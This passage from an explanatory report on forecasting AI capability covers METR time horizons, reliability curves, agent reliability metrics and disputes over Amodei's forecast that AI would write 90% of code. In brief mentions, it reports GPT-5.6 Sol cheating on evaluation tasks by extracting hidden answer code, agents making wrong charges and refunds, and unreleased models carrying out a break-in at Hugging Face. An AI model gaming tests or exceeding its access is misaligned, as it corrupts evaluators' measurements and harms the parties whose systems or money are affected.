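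A developer who films ten attempts and publishes the best one needs only one success, so repeated attempts can make up for a very low success rate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, about 3/*p* attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success, which is the 3/*n* rule for rare failures rearranged. An agent that succeeds once in 100 tries will therefore probably produce a good video within 300. Viewers who don't know the number of attempts can infer almost nothing about the success rate.

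The second formula applies to a customer who depends on the agent every day. If a business gives an agent ten jobs a day and wants nine days in ten to pass without a failure, the agent needs a success rate of about 98.95% on each job. With 100 jobs a day, it needs about 99.9%.

Benchmark designers report both quantities, averaged over many tasks. As Rabanser and colleagues explain, pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all *k* do. A mathematician with a proof checker can reasonably go by pass@k, because the checker picks out a correct proof and the failed attempts do little harm. An airline can't judge a booking agent that way, because a later success doesn't undo a wrong cancellation.

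Real attempts are less independent than the formulas assume, because an agent often succeeds at a given task every time or fails every time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent has a 50% chance of success on each attempt at the mixed tasks, its average success rate is 50%, its pass@10 is about 67% and its pass^10 is about 33%. Ten independent attempts at 50% would give 99.9% and 0.1%. A user who can tell in advance which tasks the agent always completes can therefore rely on it for those tasks much more than its average suggests.

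### METR's time horizon

Success rates also fall as tasks get longer. METR, which ran the study of maintainers, uses this pattern to measure progress. It tracks an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task the agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

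METR first has skilled professionals do the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Where nobody has completed a task, it estimates the time. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and software marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% towards zero, to the agent's success against the logarithm of task length. In the version that METR (2026) set out in March, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is

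1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls. Once METR has estimated these two numbers, it can read off the horizon for any success rate *p*, which is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β). At 50% this is simply *h*. At 80% it is *h* divided by 4^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project before. The agent's own working time is different, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

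Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026. The table gives four of the newest, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
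| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

The ranking of the models depends on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6 has nearly twice the 50% horizon of Gemini 3.1 Pro but a shorter 80% horizon, although the intervals overlap so much that the true ranking could be different.

The estimated speed of progress depends on the year in which the trend starts. When it enlarged its task set in January, METR (2026) calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 (with an interval of 107 to 161) and every 89 days since 2024. Metavert gives 129 days for the current fit since 2023. Doubling times of seven months and four months are therefore both defensible, and a forecaster who expects the recent pace to continue would choose four or even three.

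### Limits of the task set

The January task set has 228 tasks. Only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and people have completed just five of those under timed conditions, so METR estimated how long the other 26 would take. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, including the figure for Claude Mythos Preview.

A small share of the tasks can change the estimated horizon substantially. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply very good at the kind of optimization problem that several of them contain.

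Cheating also complicates the measurement. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol fulfils a forecast that some model would reach a 24-hour horizon by mid-2026 could therefore depend on a scoring rule that the forecaster may never have considered.

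The horizons apply mainly to software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and visual computer use, which means operating a computer through its screen. In a 2026 discussion of the method's limits for METR, Kwa puts the horizon for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than the one for software. At the same rate of progress, visual computer use would reach a given horizon 5.3 to 6.6 doubling times later than software.

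### Constant risk per minute

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for why agents fail at longer tasks. If an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured by how long the task takes a human, its chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length, and its 50% horizon is the half-life. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

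This would happen if a long task were a chain of small steps and the agent could not recover from a failure at any of them. With 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 36% of the time.

If the risk of failure is constant throughout a task, the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon. For 99% this is 0.01005/0.6931, or about 1/69. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 52 seconds or less.

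The delay is the time the horizon takes to grow by a factor of 69, which is 6.1 doublings (log₂ 69). If a doubling takes four months, agents reach 99% on tasks of a given length about two years after they reach 50%; if it takes seven months, the delay is about three and a half years. Each further nine, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, divides the horizon by ten and adds 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months at the four-month pace and 23 at the seven-month pace.

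This calculation assumes that horizons at every success rate double at the same speed. The assumption has some support, since Ord notes that in METR's original data the doubling time was 212 days at 50% and 213 days at 80%.

### The same question with a logistic curve

METR's own curve gives a longer delay. The 80% horizons in the table are between about a tenth and a quarter of the 50% horizons, and a fifth is a reasonable middle value. With that value, 4^(1/β) = 5, so 1/β = ln 5/ln 4, or 1.161. At 99%, (1/*p* − 1) equals 1/99, so the 99% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 99^1.161, or about 207, which is 7.7 doublings instead of 6.1.

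Hamilton (2026) fitted a third candidate, the Weibull curve, to METR's data. Engineers and medical researchers use this curve when the risk of failure changes over time. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 if the risk is constant, as Ord assumed, and below 1 if the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of κ for AI models were all below 1, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. A Weibull curve whose 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon has a κ of 0.70, which is within that range.

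The table shows how many times shorter the horizon becomes at each success rate, and the resulting delay. The shorter delay assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, and the longer one assumes that it doubles every seven months.

| Required success rate | Constant risk | Logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.1 times (7–11 months) | 5 times (9–16 months) | 5 times (9–16 months) |
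| 90% | 6.6 times (11–19 months) | 13 times (15–26 months) | 15 times (15–27 months) |
| 99% | 69 times (2.0–3.6 years) | 207 times (2.6–4.5 years) | 410 times (2.9–5.1 years) |
| 99.9% | 690 times (3.1–5.5 years) | 3,000 times (3.9–6.7 years) | 10,800 times (4.5–7.8 years) |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour. The first model in Metavert's list with an 80% horizon above an hour was GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That delay of about ten months fits the logistic column in the first row at the recent pace. This is a weak test, because METR estimated both horizons from logistic curves and the intervals are wide.

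Nobody has such a check for 99%. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months from February 2025, they would become 99% reliable on one-hour software tasks around March 2027 under constant risk, September 2027 on the logistic curve and January 2028 on the Weibull. With seven-month doublings, the dates run from September 2028 to March 2030. The same measurements are therefore consistent with any date from early 2025 to 2030 for when AI will do an hour's programming, depending on the required success rate, the curve and the doubling time.

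### Why the data can't choose a curve

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of constant risk and accepted Hamilton's finding, mainly because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. For a given 50% horizon, declining risk makes agents better at very long tasks than Ord had first suggested, and worse at short ones.

One explanation for the falling risk is that agents settle into a task and make fewer mistakes later on. Ord pointed out another in 2025. If some tasks are riskier per minute than others, agents will fail many of the risky ones early, and the tasks still in progress will be mostly safe ones. The average risk then falls even if it stays constant within every task. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks and never solved another third, which suggests that tasks of similar length differ a lot.

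The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that each fit better for seven models, with the logistic slightly better overall. But Ord reports that when both are fitted to the full data, the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The gap is much smaller in the table above, where both curves must agree at 80%. A factor of 20 is 4.3 doublings, or another 17 months even at the faster pace. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

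Extending a curve this far can also produce absurd results. Hamilton estimated a κ of 0.37 for people, and in METR's original data people succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. On a Weibull curve with those values, a skilled professional would be 99% reliable only on tasks lasting about 0.06 seconds. Kwa says that people often failed METR's tasks for irrelevant reasons, so this result probably comes from a fault in the data.

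The logistic curve has a similar weakness on very short tasks. It predicts that agents will almost always succeed, but they occasionally fail, and those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower. METR showed the effect by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

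The same formula, applied to the horizons in the earlier table, gives a 99% horizon of about three minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6. This is not enough to conclude that Gemini is nearly ten times as reliable. METR also tried a version in which no agent's success rate can exceed 99.5%, however short the task. In that version a 99.9% horizon doesn't exist, however many times horizons double.

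Epoch AI made a similar extrapolation when the best model's 50% horizon was about an hour, and got a 99% horizon of under a minute. Assuming constant risk gives nearly the same answer for that model, because its 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. The curves differ more for most newer models.

Even the 80% figures are in dispute. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted on a forum, argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. It accounts for how greatly tasks of equal length can differ in difficulty, which means that an agent with an 80% chance of completing a typical one-hour task has a lower average success rate across all one-hour tasks. In the comments, people who work with METR reply that its curve already accounts for this because it includes the hard tasks. One of them had built a comparable model whose 80%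 horizons were about twice METR's. Part of the disagreement comes from the many tasks whose human times are only estimates, since errors in those times look like differences in difficulty. In the reanalysis, requiring an 80% chance of success on a random month-long task, rather than a typical one, delays the milestone by 11 to 20 months, depending on the assumed shape of future growth.

A bigger benchmark could settle some of this. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks for each range of task lengths, more than METR's entire set. This matches the 3/*n* rule, under which 300 tasks without a failure show that the failure rate is below 1%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors. If 2% of them were impossible, a perfect agent would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero. Hamilton thinks researchers would need more than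 10,000 tasks to distinguish the logistic from the Weibull at failure rates around 0.01%.

Until such a benchmark exists, any date for highly reliable AI depends mostly on which curve the forecaster prefers. Comparing agents with people instead of a fixed success rate also depends on the curve. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* thought that Claude 4.5 had basically caught up with people in how gradually its success falls as tasks get longer, but Hamilton's refit, which included Claude Opus 4.5, still showed a clear difference.

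### Reliability compared with accuracy

A 99% success rate does not measure whether the remaining 1% of failures are predictable or how much harm they do. Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these separately by dividing reliability into four parts, with twelve metrics in total. The first version of their study covered 14 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and late 2025.

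Rabanser's team used two benchmarks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants. These tasks involve browsing the web and handling files. In τ-bench, an agent deals with airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the remaining 26. They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

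| Part of reliability | Metrics | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same result; same types of action; same order of actions; similar cost | Low for all models; agents chose similar actions but varied the order |
| Robustness | Success after tool faults, changed formats and rephrased instructions | Near the maximum for faults and formats; rephrasing still caused failures |
| Predictability | Confidence matches success rate; confidence is higher for successes than failures; Brier score | The first improved; the second improved on τ-bench but mostly worsened on GAIA |
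| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule; how much harm results | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

Accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. The overall reliability score, which averages the first three parts, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they can attempt a task in more ways.

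The published consistency formula divides the variance of a task's five results by the largest variance possible at that success rate. When each result is either a success or a failure, every task with mixed results gets the same low score, whether the agent succeeded once or four times. Tasks with five successes or five failures get a full score. The metric therefore depends only on the share of tasks with mixed results, which equals pass@5 minus pass^5. *New Paper* (Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan) reports scores from 30% to 75%, so the five runs disagreed on between 20% and 56% of the tasks.

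This definition can make progress look like a decline. A model that fails a hard task five times out of five is perfectly consistent. A successor that solves it two times out of five scores lower on consistency, even though users would prefer it. Some of reliability's lag behind accuracy may come from this, and some from two robustness metrics that were already near their maximum. Neither explains why agents on GAIA got worse at telling their successes from their failures, which is perhaps the study's most worrying result for anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

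The researchers acknowledge that their choice of metrics is partly subjective, although they fixed the list before running the experiments. They also acknowledge that unpredictable failures might stop mattering once they are rare enough. For high-stakes unsupervised work, they think that would take between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy, and they doubt that language-model agents are on course for it. They add that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. A straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years.

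They reject the straight line because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because every extra nine also takes the same time under constant risk, and 13 months per nine would bring large changes within a few years. But METR's trend measures how often agents succeed, while the researchers are asking whether agents repeat their successes and know when they are about to fail. An agent's success rate could rise quickly even if it improved slowly in these other respects.

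Rabanser and colleagues added a fifteenth model to the version of their reliability study that they presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, and their conclusion stayed the same. METR's 80% horizon, meanwhile, grew from about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about three hours for the early Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Mythos Preview is newer than the models in the first version of the reliability study. Rabanser and colleagues plan to launch a public index of agent reliability, which would let forecasters set a threshold for consistency or predictability and check whether AI has reached it.

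## Forecasts of how much code AI will write

Some forecasts are about how much people will use AI, not how often it succeeds. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write 90% of code. Anthropic, Google and several survey companies have since published figures for AI's share of code, but people still disagree about whether he was right.

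### What Amodei predicted

Amodei made the forecast on 10 March 2025 at an event transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). The council's president, Michael Froman, had asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them idle on a basic income. Amodei turned to programming, where he thought AI was advancing fastest. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". In twelve months, he said, "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code".

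He then said that programmers would still specify what the program was for, settle its overall design, make it work with other people's code and judge whether it was secure. He expected AI to take over these tasks eventually, but gave no date. The survival of programmers' jobs is therefore no evidence against the forecast.

The first half of the forecast had a clear deadline of 10 September 2025. The second half is much harder to judge, because "may" commits Amodei to almost nothing. Fortune (2025) dropped the "may" from a photo caption and changed "the code" to "all the code produced". In January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the forecast as "up to 90%" within six to nine months, which is easier to meet and has a later deadline.

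Amodei had not said whose code he meant or how to count it.

### September 2025

If he meant only that some teams would reach 90%, he was right almost immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* cites Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, as saying that AI tools had written at least 95% of the code at about a quarter of the firm's Winter 2025 companies. New companies are an easy case because they have no old code to maintain.

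If he meant all software, he was wrong. At the end of 2024, programmers in the United States were using AI for about a third of new functions, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, which describes a study of Python code on GitHub. After the six months were up, The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to grade the forecast. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code, and 20% to 25% of the code that people put into use. A chatbot's reading of industry surveys is weak evidence, but both estimates are far below the 90% he forecast.

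Most of the argument has been about Anthropic. In September 2025 Amodei said Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the company's code. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said it was true of many teams, but "not uniformly".

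Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined these statements that month in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He drew on Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. He concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but only about 50% across the company. If all useful code counted, including single-use scripts, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%.

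Greenblatt also set out resolution criteria, which Amodei had not. He would count the kind of code that employees write or might have written, probably measured by what they merge. This includes code that nobody would have bothered to write without AI. He would exclude code that models produce during their own training, and probably one-off scripts. Amodei's forecast failed by these criteria. Outsiders can't check Greenblatt's private conversations, but the company's later figures are consistent with his estimate.

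He read "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. A 65% forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

### March 2026 and after

By the twelve-month date, some engineers had stopped writing code. Nolan (2026) reported in January, in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, that Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, had written no code for more than two months.

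The company as a whole had not reached that level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share sale that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026).

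If both figures measure the same thing, Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, or 8 to 12 months after the deadline. Greenblatt had guessed 9 to 15 months. Amodei was right about his company's direction, but reaching 90% took at least three times as long as the midpoint of his range.

Google's share was similar to Anthropic's in late 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved the AI-generated code.

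Estimates for the rest of the industry are lower and less certain. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. A 2026 survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the share of AI-generated code at 47%, although 90% of the developers used AI agents every week (reported in Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). Both surveys rely on people's own estimates, and nobody has measured the whole industry. *Agentic Much?* (2026) looked for traces that agents leave in code and estimated that 16% to 23% of 129,134 GitHub projects had adopted agents. That is a share of projects, so it can't be compared with the surveys' shares of code.

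### AI's share can rise without people writing less

AI's share of the code also depends on how much code is written in total. If people write as many lines as before and the total grows *g*-fold, AI's share is 1 − 1/*g*, so a tenfold increase gives 90%.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, when AI wrote very little of it. If engineers had kept writing as much code themselves as in 2024, AI would have written 87.5% of the total. Anthropic's published figure of "more than 80%" for AI's share therefore doesn't show that its staff wrote less code than before, assuming the typical engineer is close to the average.

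金融界 reports that code output in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If Claude wrote 90% of that code, people would have written about four and a half times as much as in 2024, which is hard to believe. Claude's share was probably nearer 98%, unless code generated by other tools was counted as written by people. Line counts are also volatile, since one large rewrite can add hundreds of thousands of lines in days. Anthropic called the earlier eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

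### Ninety percent of the lines, most of the hours

Even if AI writes 90% of the lines that people would otherwise have typed for a new feature, the team may save much less than 90% of its time. The team would still have to decide what to build, and it would spend slightly longer on review because its members didn't write most of the code.

| Work | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 30 | 30 |
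| Writing code | 40 | 4 |
| Review and testing | 30 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 70 |

The team gets 43% more done per hour but still spends 66 of its original 100 hours on specification and review. Having AI write the last tenth of the lines as well would save only four more hours, while halving the time for review and testing would save 18.

The saving is even smaller if engineers keep the hardest code for themselves, which Amodei mentioned in October 2025 as one option. If that last tenth took 20 hours instead of four, the total would be 86 hours and the gain only 16%.

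In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In the example above, which uses invented hours, a fourfold gain would mean finishing in 25 hours, so AI would also have to do more than half of the specification and review. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers' productivity would less than double.

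### A company that doubled its output of changes

A mid-sized software company outside the AI labs provides a better test, because researchers could follow its developers for 28 months. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes) per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers.

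By April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. Active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About four of the 44 were not AI-authored, so AI had replaced most of the changes people used to write themselves. If people had kept writing as much as before, a 90% AI share would have meant a tenfold increase in output instead of a doubling.

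AI may not have caused the whole increase. To separate its effect, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain at April 2026 levels of use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at about the same time, and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average gain from adoption alone range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

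The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. The setting was close to a best case, with no limit on spending for AI tools. The gain was 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

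The target did not show how much code review changed. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, about 32% had no human review and only about 10% were not AI-authored, so at least a fifth must have been AI-authored and had no human review. Most changes at the company did get an automated review.

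The technology chief had named a unit, a population and a deadline, so it is clear that the company met the target in the tenth month, although the target didn't require anyone to read the code.

### From lines of code to releases

More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 might have been using it privately.

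Autocomplete raised the number of commits, which are bundles of related changes that a developer saves together, by an estimated 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the estimated increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The table shows how much activity grew with all three generations of tools.

| What the researchers counted | Activity after adoption, as a multiple of the earlier level |
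|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

If a developer produced 17.3 times as many lines of code while typing the same amount themselves, AI would be writing 94% of their code. That share would satisfy Amodei's forecast, but the developer might still publish only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the human work between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for that work. Suppose that, in their model, 1% more code at first raises the output of the next stage by 0.5%. If human effort stays fixed, even unlimited code multiplies that output by only (1 − 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26, a 26% increase.

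The study covers public projects, so it misses most of the software that companies write for themselves. The estimate for releases also leaves out the many developers who had published none in the weeks before they adopted AI. But data from four app marketplaces show a similar pattern. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users haven't found them yet.

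### Verdicts on Amodei's forecast

The last column of the table treats "may" as if Amodei had made a firm prediction.

| Reading | 90% by September 2025 | Essentially all by March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Some teams or engineers | Met | Met |
| Anthropic, all useful code including one-off scripts | Possibly met | Unknown |
| Anthropic, merged lines | Not met: about 50% in October 2025 | Not met: a little over 80% in May 2026 |
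| All software | Not met | Not met: surveys suggest under half |
| Work that nobody specifies or reviews | Not met, and not what he predicted | Not met |

The third row is the fairest test of what Amodei could have known, since he ran the company and could have asked for the number. The fourth row is closer to how most listeners probably understood him, because he was answering a question about everyone's jobs.

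No one can check a forecast about AI use unless it specifies a unit, a population and a level of human involvement. Amodei could have specified all three by predicting that, by 10 September 2025, AI would write 90% of the lines of code merged at Anthropic each month, with engineers specifying and reviewing the work. That forecast would have been wrong, and Anthropic could have confirmed that from its own records.

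## Which threshold suits which forecast

Amodei could have prevented most of the argument about his forecast by being specific, but he would still have had to choose a threshold. People who judge AI forecasts tend to favour either demonstration or deployment as the threshold. There are good arguments for each, but each gives the wrong answer for some kinds of task.

### The case for demonstration

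The case for the demonstration threshold rests on three premises: a forecast that "AI can do" something is about an ability; a machine can have an ability that nobody uses, because use also depends on law, price and demand; and one witnessed success proves the ability. If all three are true, the milestone is reached at the first success, even if nobody ever buys the machine.

Whether a forecast is about ability depends on its wording. "AI can write code" is clearly about ability, while Amodei's forecast was also about what programmers choose to do.

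Abilities can go unused. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition". They were far too optimistic about the date, since no computer beat a reigning champion in a match until IBM's Deep Blue did in 1997. But the exception was sensible, because computers still aren't allowed to compete for the title.

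Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes six principles for defining it, including "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". If AGI means a system that has replaced a certain share of workers, a licensing law or public opposition could delay it without changing anything about the system. Defining AGI by the ability to replace those workers makes the system's performance the only test.

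One success does not prove that an agent can do a job, since an agent that completes 1% of its jobs and an agent that completes 99% can both produce one. An employer would describe these agents differently, so "can do the job" has no definite meaning until someone states a success rate.

Morris and colleagues require a system to do a set of tasks "at a given level of performance", and they define the levels by comparison with people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, and an "Expert" one at least as well as the 90th percentile. They say a language model that writes code but is "not reliably correct" falls short. They also warn that a system may do worse in use than in tests. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it drew better than most people, but thought it might be only Competent in practice, since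 most users could not write the prompts that produced its best pictures.

Percentiles can miss rare errors. A translation system could beat 90% of professionals on average quality and still, once in 100 texts, make a mistake that none of them would make. Morris and colleagues also did not set the share of tasks that a general system must pass, saying only that it would be very high and probably not 100%, and they proposed no benchmark. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers still saw a lack of empirical grounding and offered a framework based on cognitive abilities to provide it.

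The date of a public demonstration also depends partly on what a developer wants people to know, and when. Developers can make a weak system look capable by publishing only its best attempt, and they can hide a strong one. METR had access to internal data when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order not to help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind them.

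### The case for deployment

The best-known argument for counting a milestone as reached only once people use the technology is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the study of agent reliability. They divide the spread of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, illustrates the stages with law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to power a legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool widely is diffusion. In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the same stages in software with language models, an AI code editor and individuals who make simple apps with AI. He adds that there is a "big gap between models and products", and that tests of a model don't show whether a product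 is useful.

People plan around AI's effects, and on this account most of those effects come with diffusion. A law school deciding how many lawyers to train needs to know when firms will change how they hire, which may be years after a model first passes a bar exam. In a later essay, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, even an accurate date for AGI would not help planners much.

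Regular use also exposes failures that tests miss. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan found that a program many American hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse than its developer had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to the conclusion that AI resembles earlier technologies. The objection is fair, but a forecaster can use the three stages without accepting that conclusion. The delay between the stages is what matters for a forecast, and it is visible even in programming, where AI has increased the amount of code far more than the number of releases.

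Deployment is a problematic final test because a deployed system can soon be withdrawn, as happened with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. In August 2023 California allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco, day and night. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company stopped its driverless service across the country. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

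A forecast that Cruise would run round-the-clock driverless taxis by September 2023 was correct, but by November, after a crash, there was no service. The crash supports part of the case for using deployment as the threshold, since it revealed a flaw that testing had missed. But a judge using that threshold would already have marked the forecast as met. A forecaster can guard against this by requiring the service to run for a further year without a suspension over safety.

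Deployment can also come too late or not happen at all. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in November that the two companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Her sources, who numbered more than two dozen, described a debate about keeping future models for internal use only. Under a deployment threshold, the abilities of such models would not count until outsiders could use them.

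Unreleased models already have effects outside the companies that develop them. Mills notes that an unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and that unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also affect research inside the companies. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and data generation but that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The usual definition of deployment excludes such use, but a forecast of the pace of AI research should count it, because much of the effect may happen inside the developer.

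### When one success is enough

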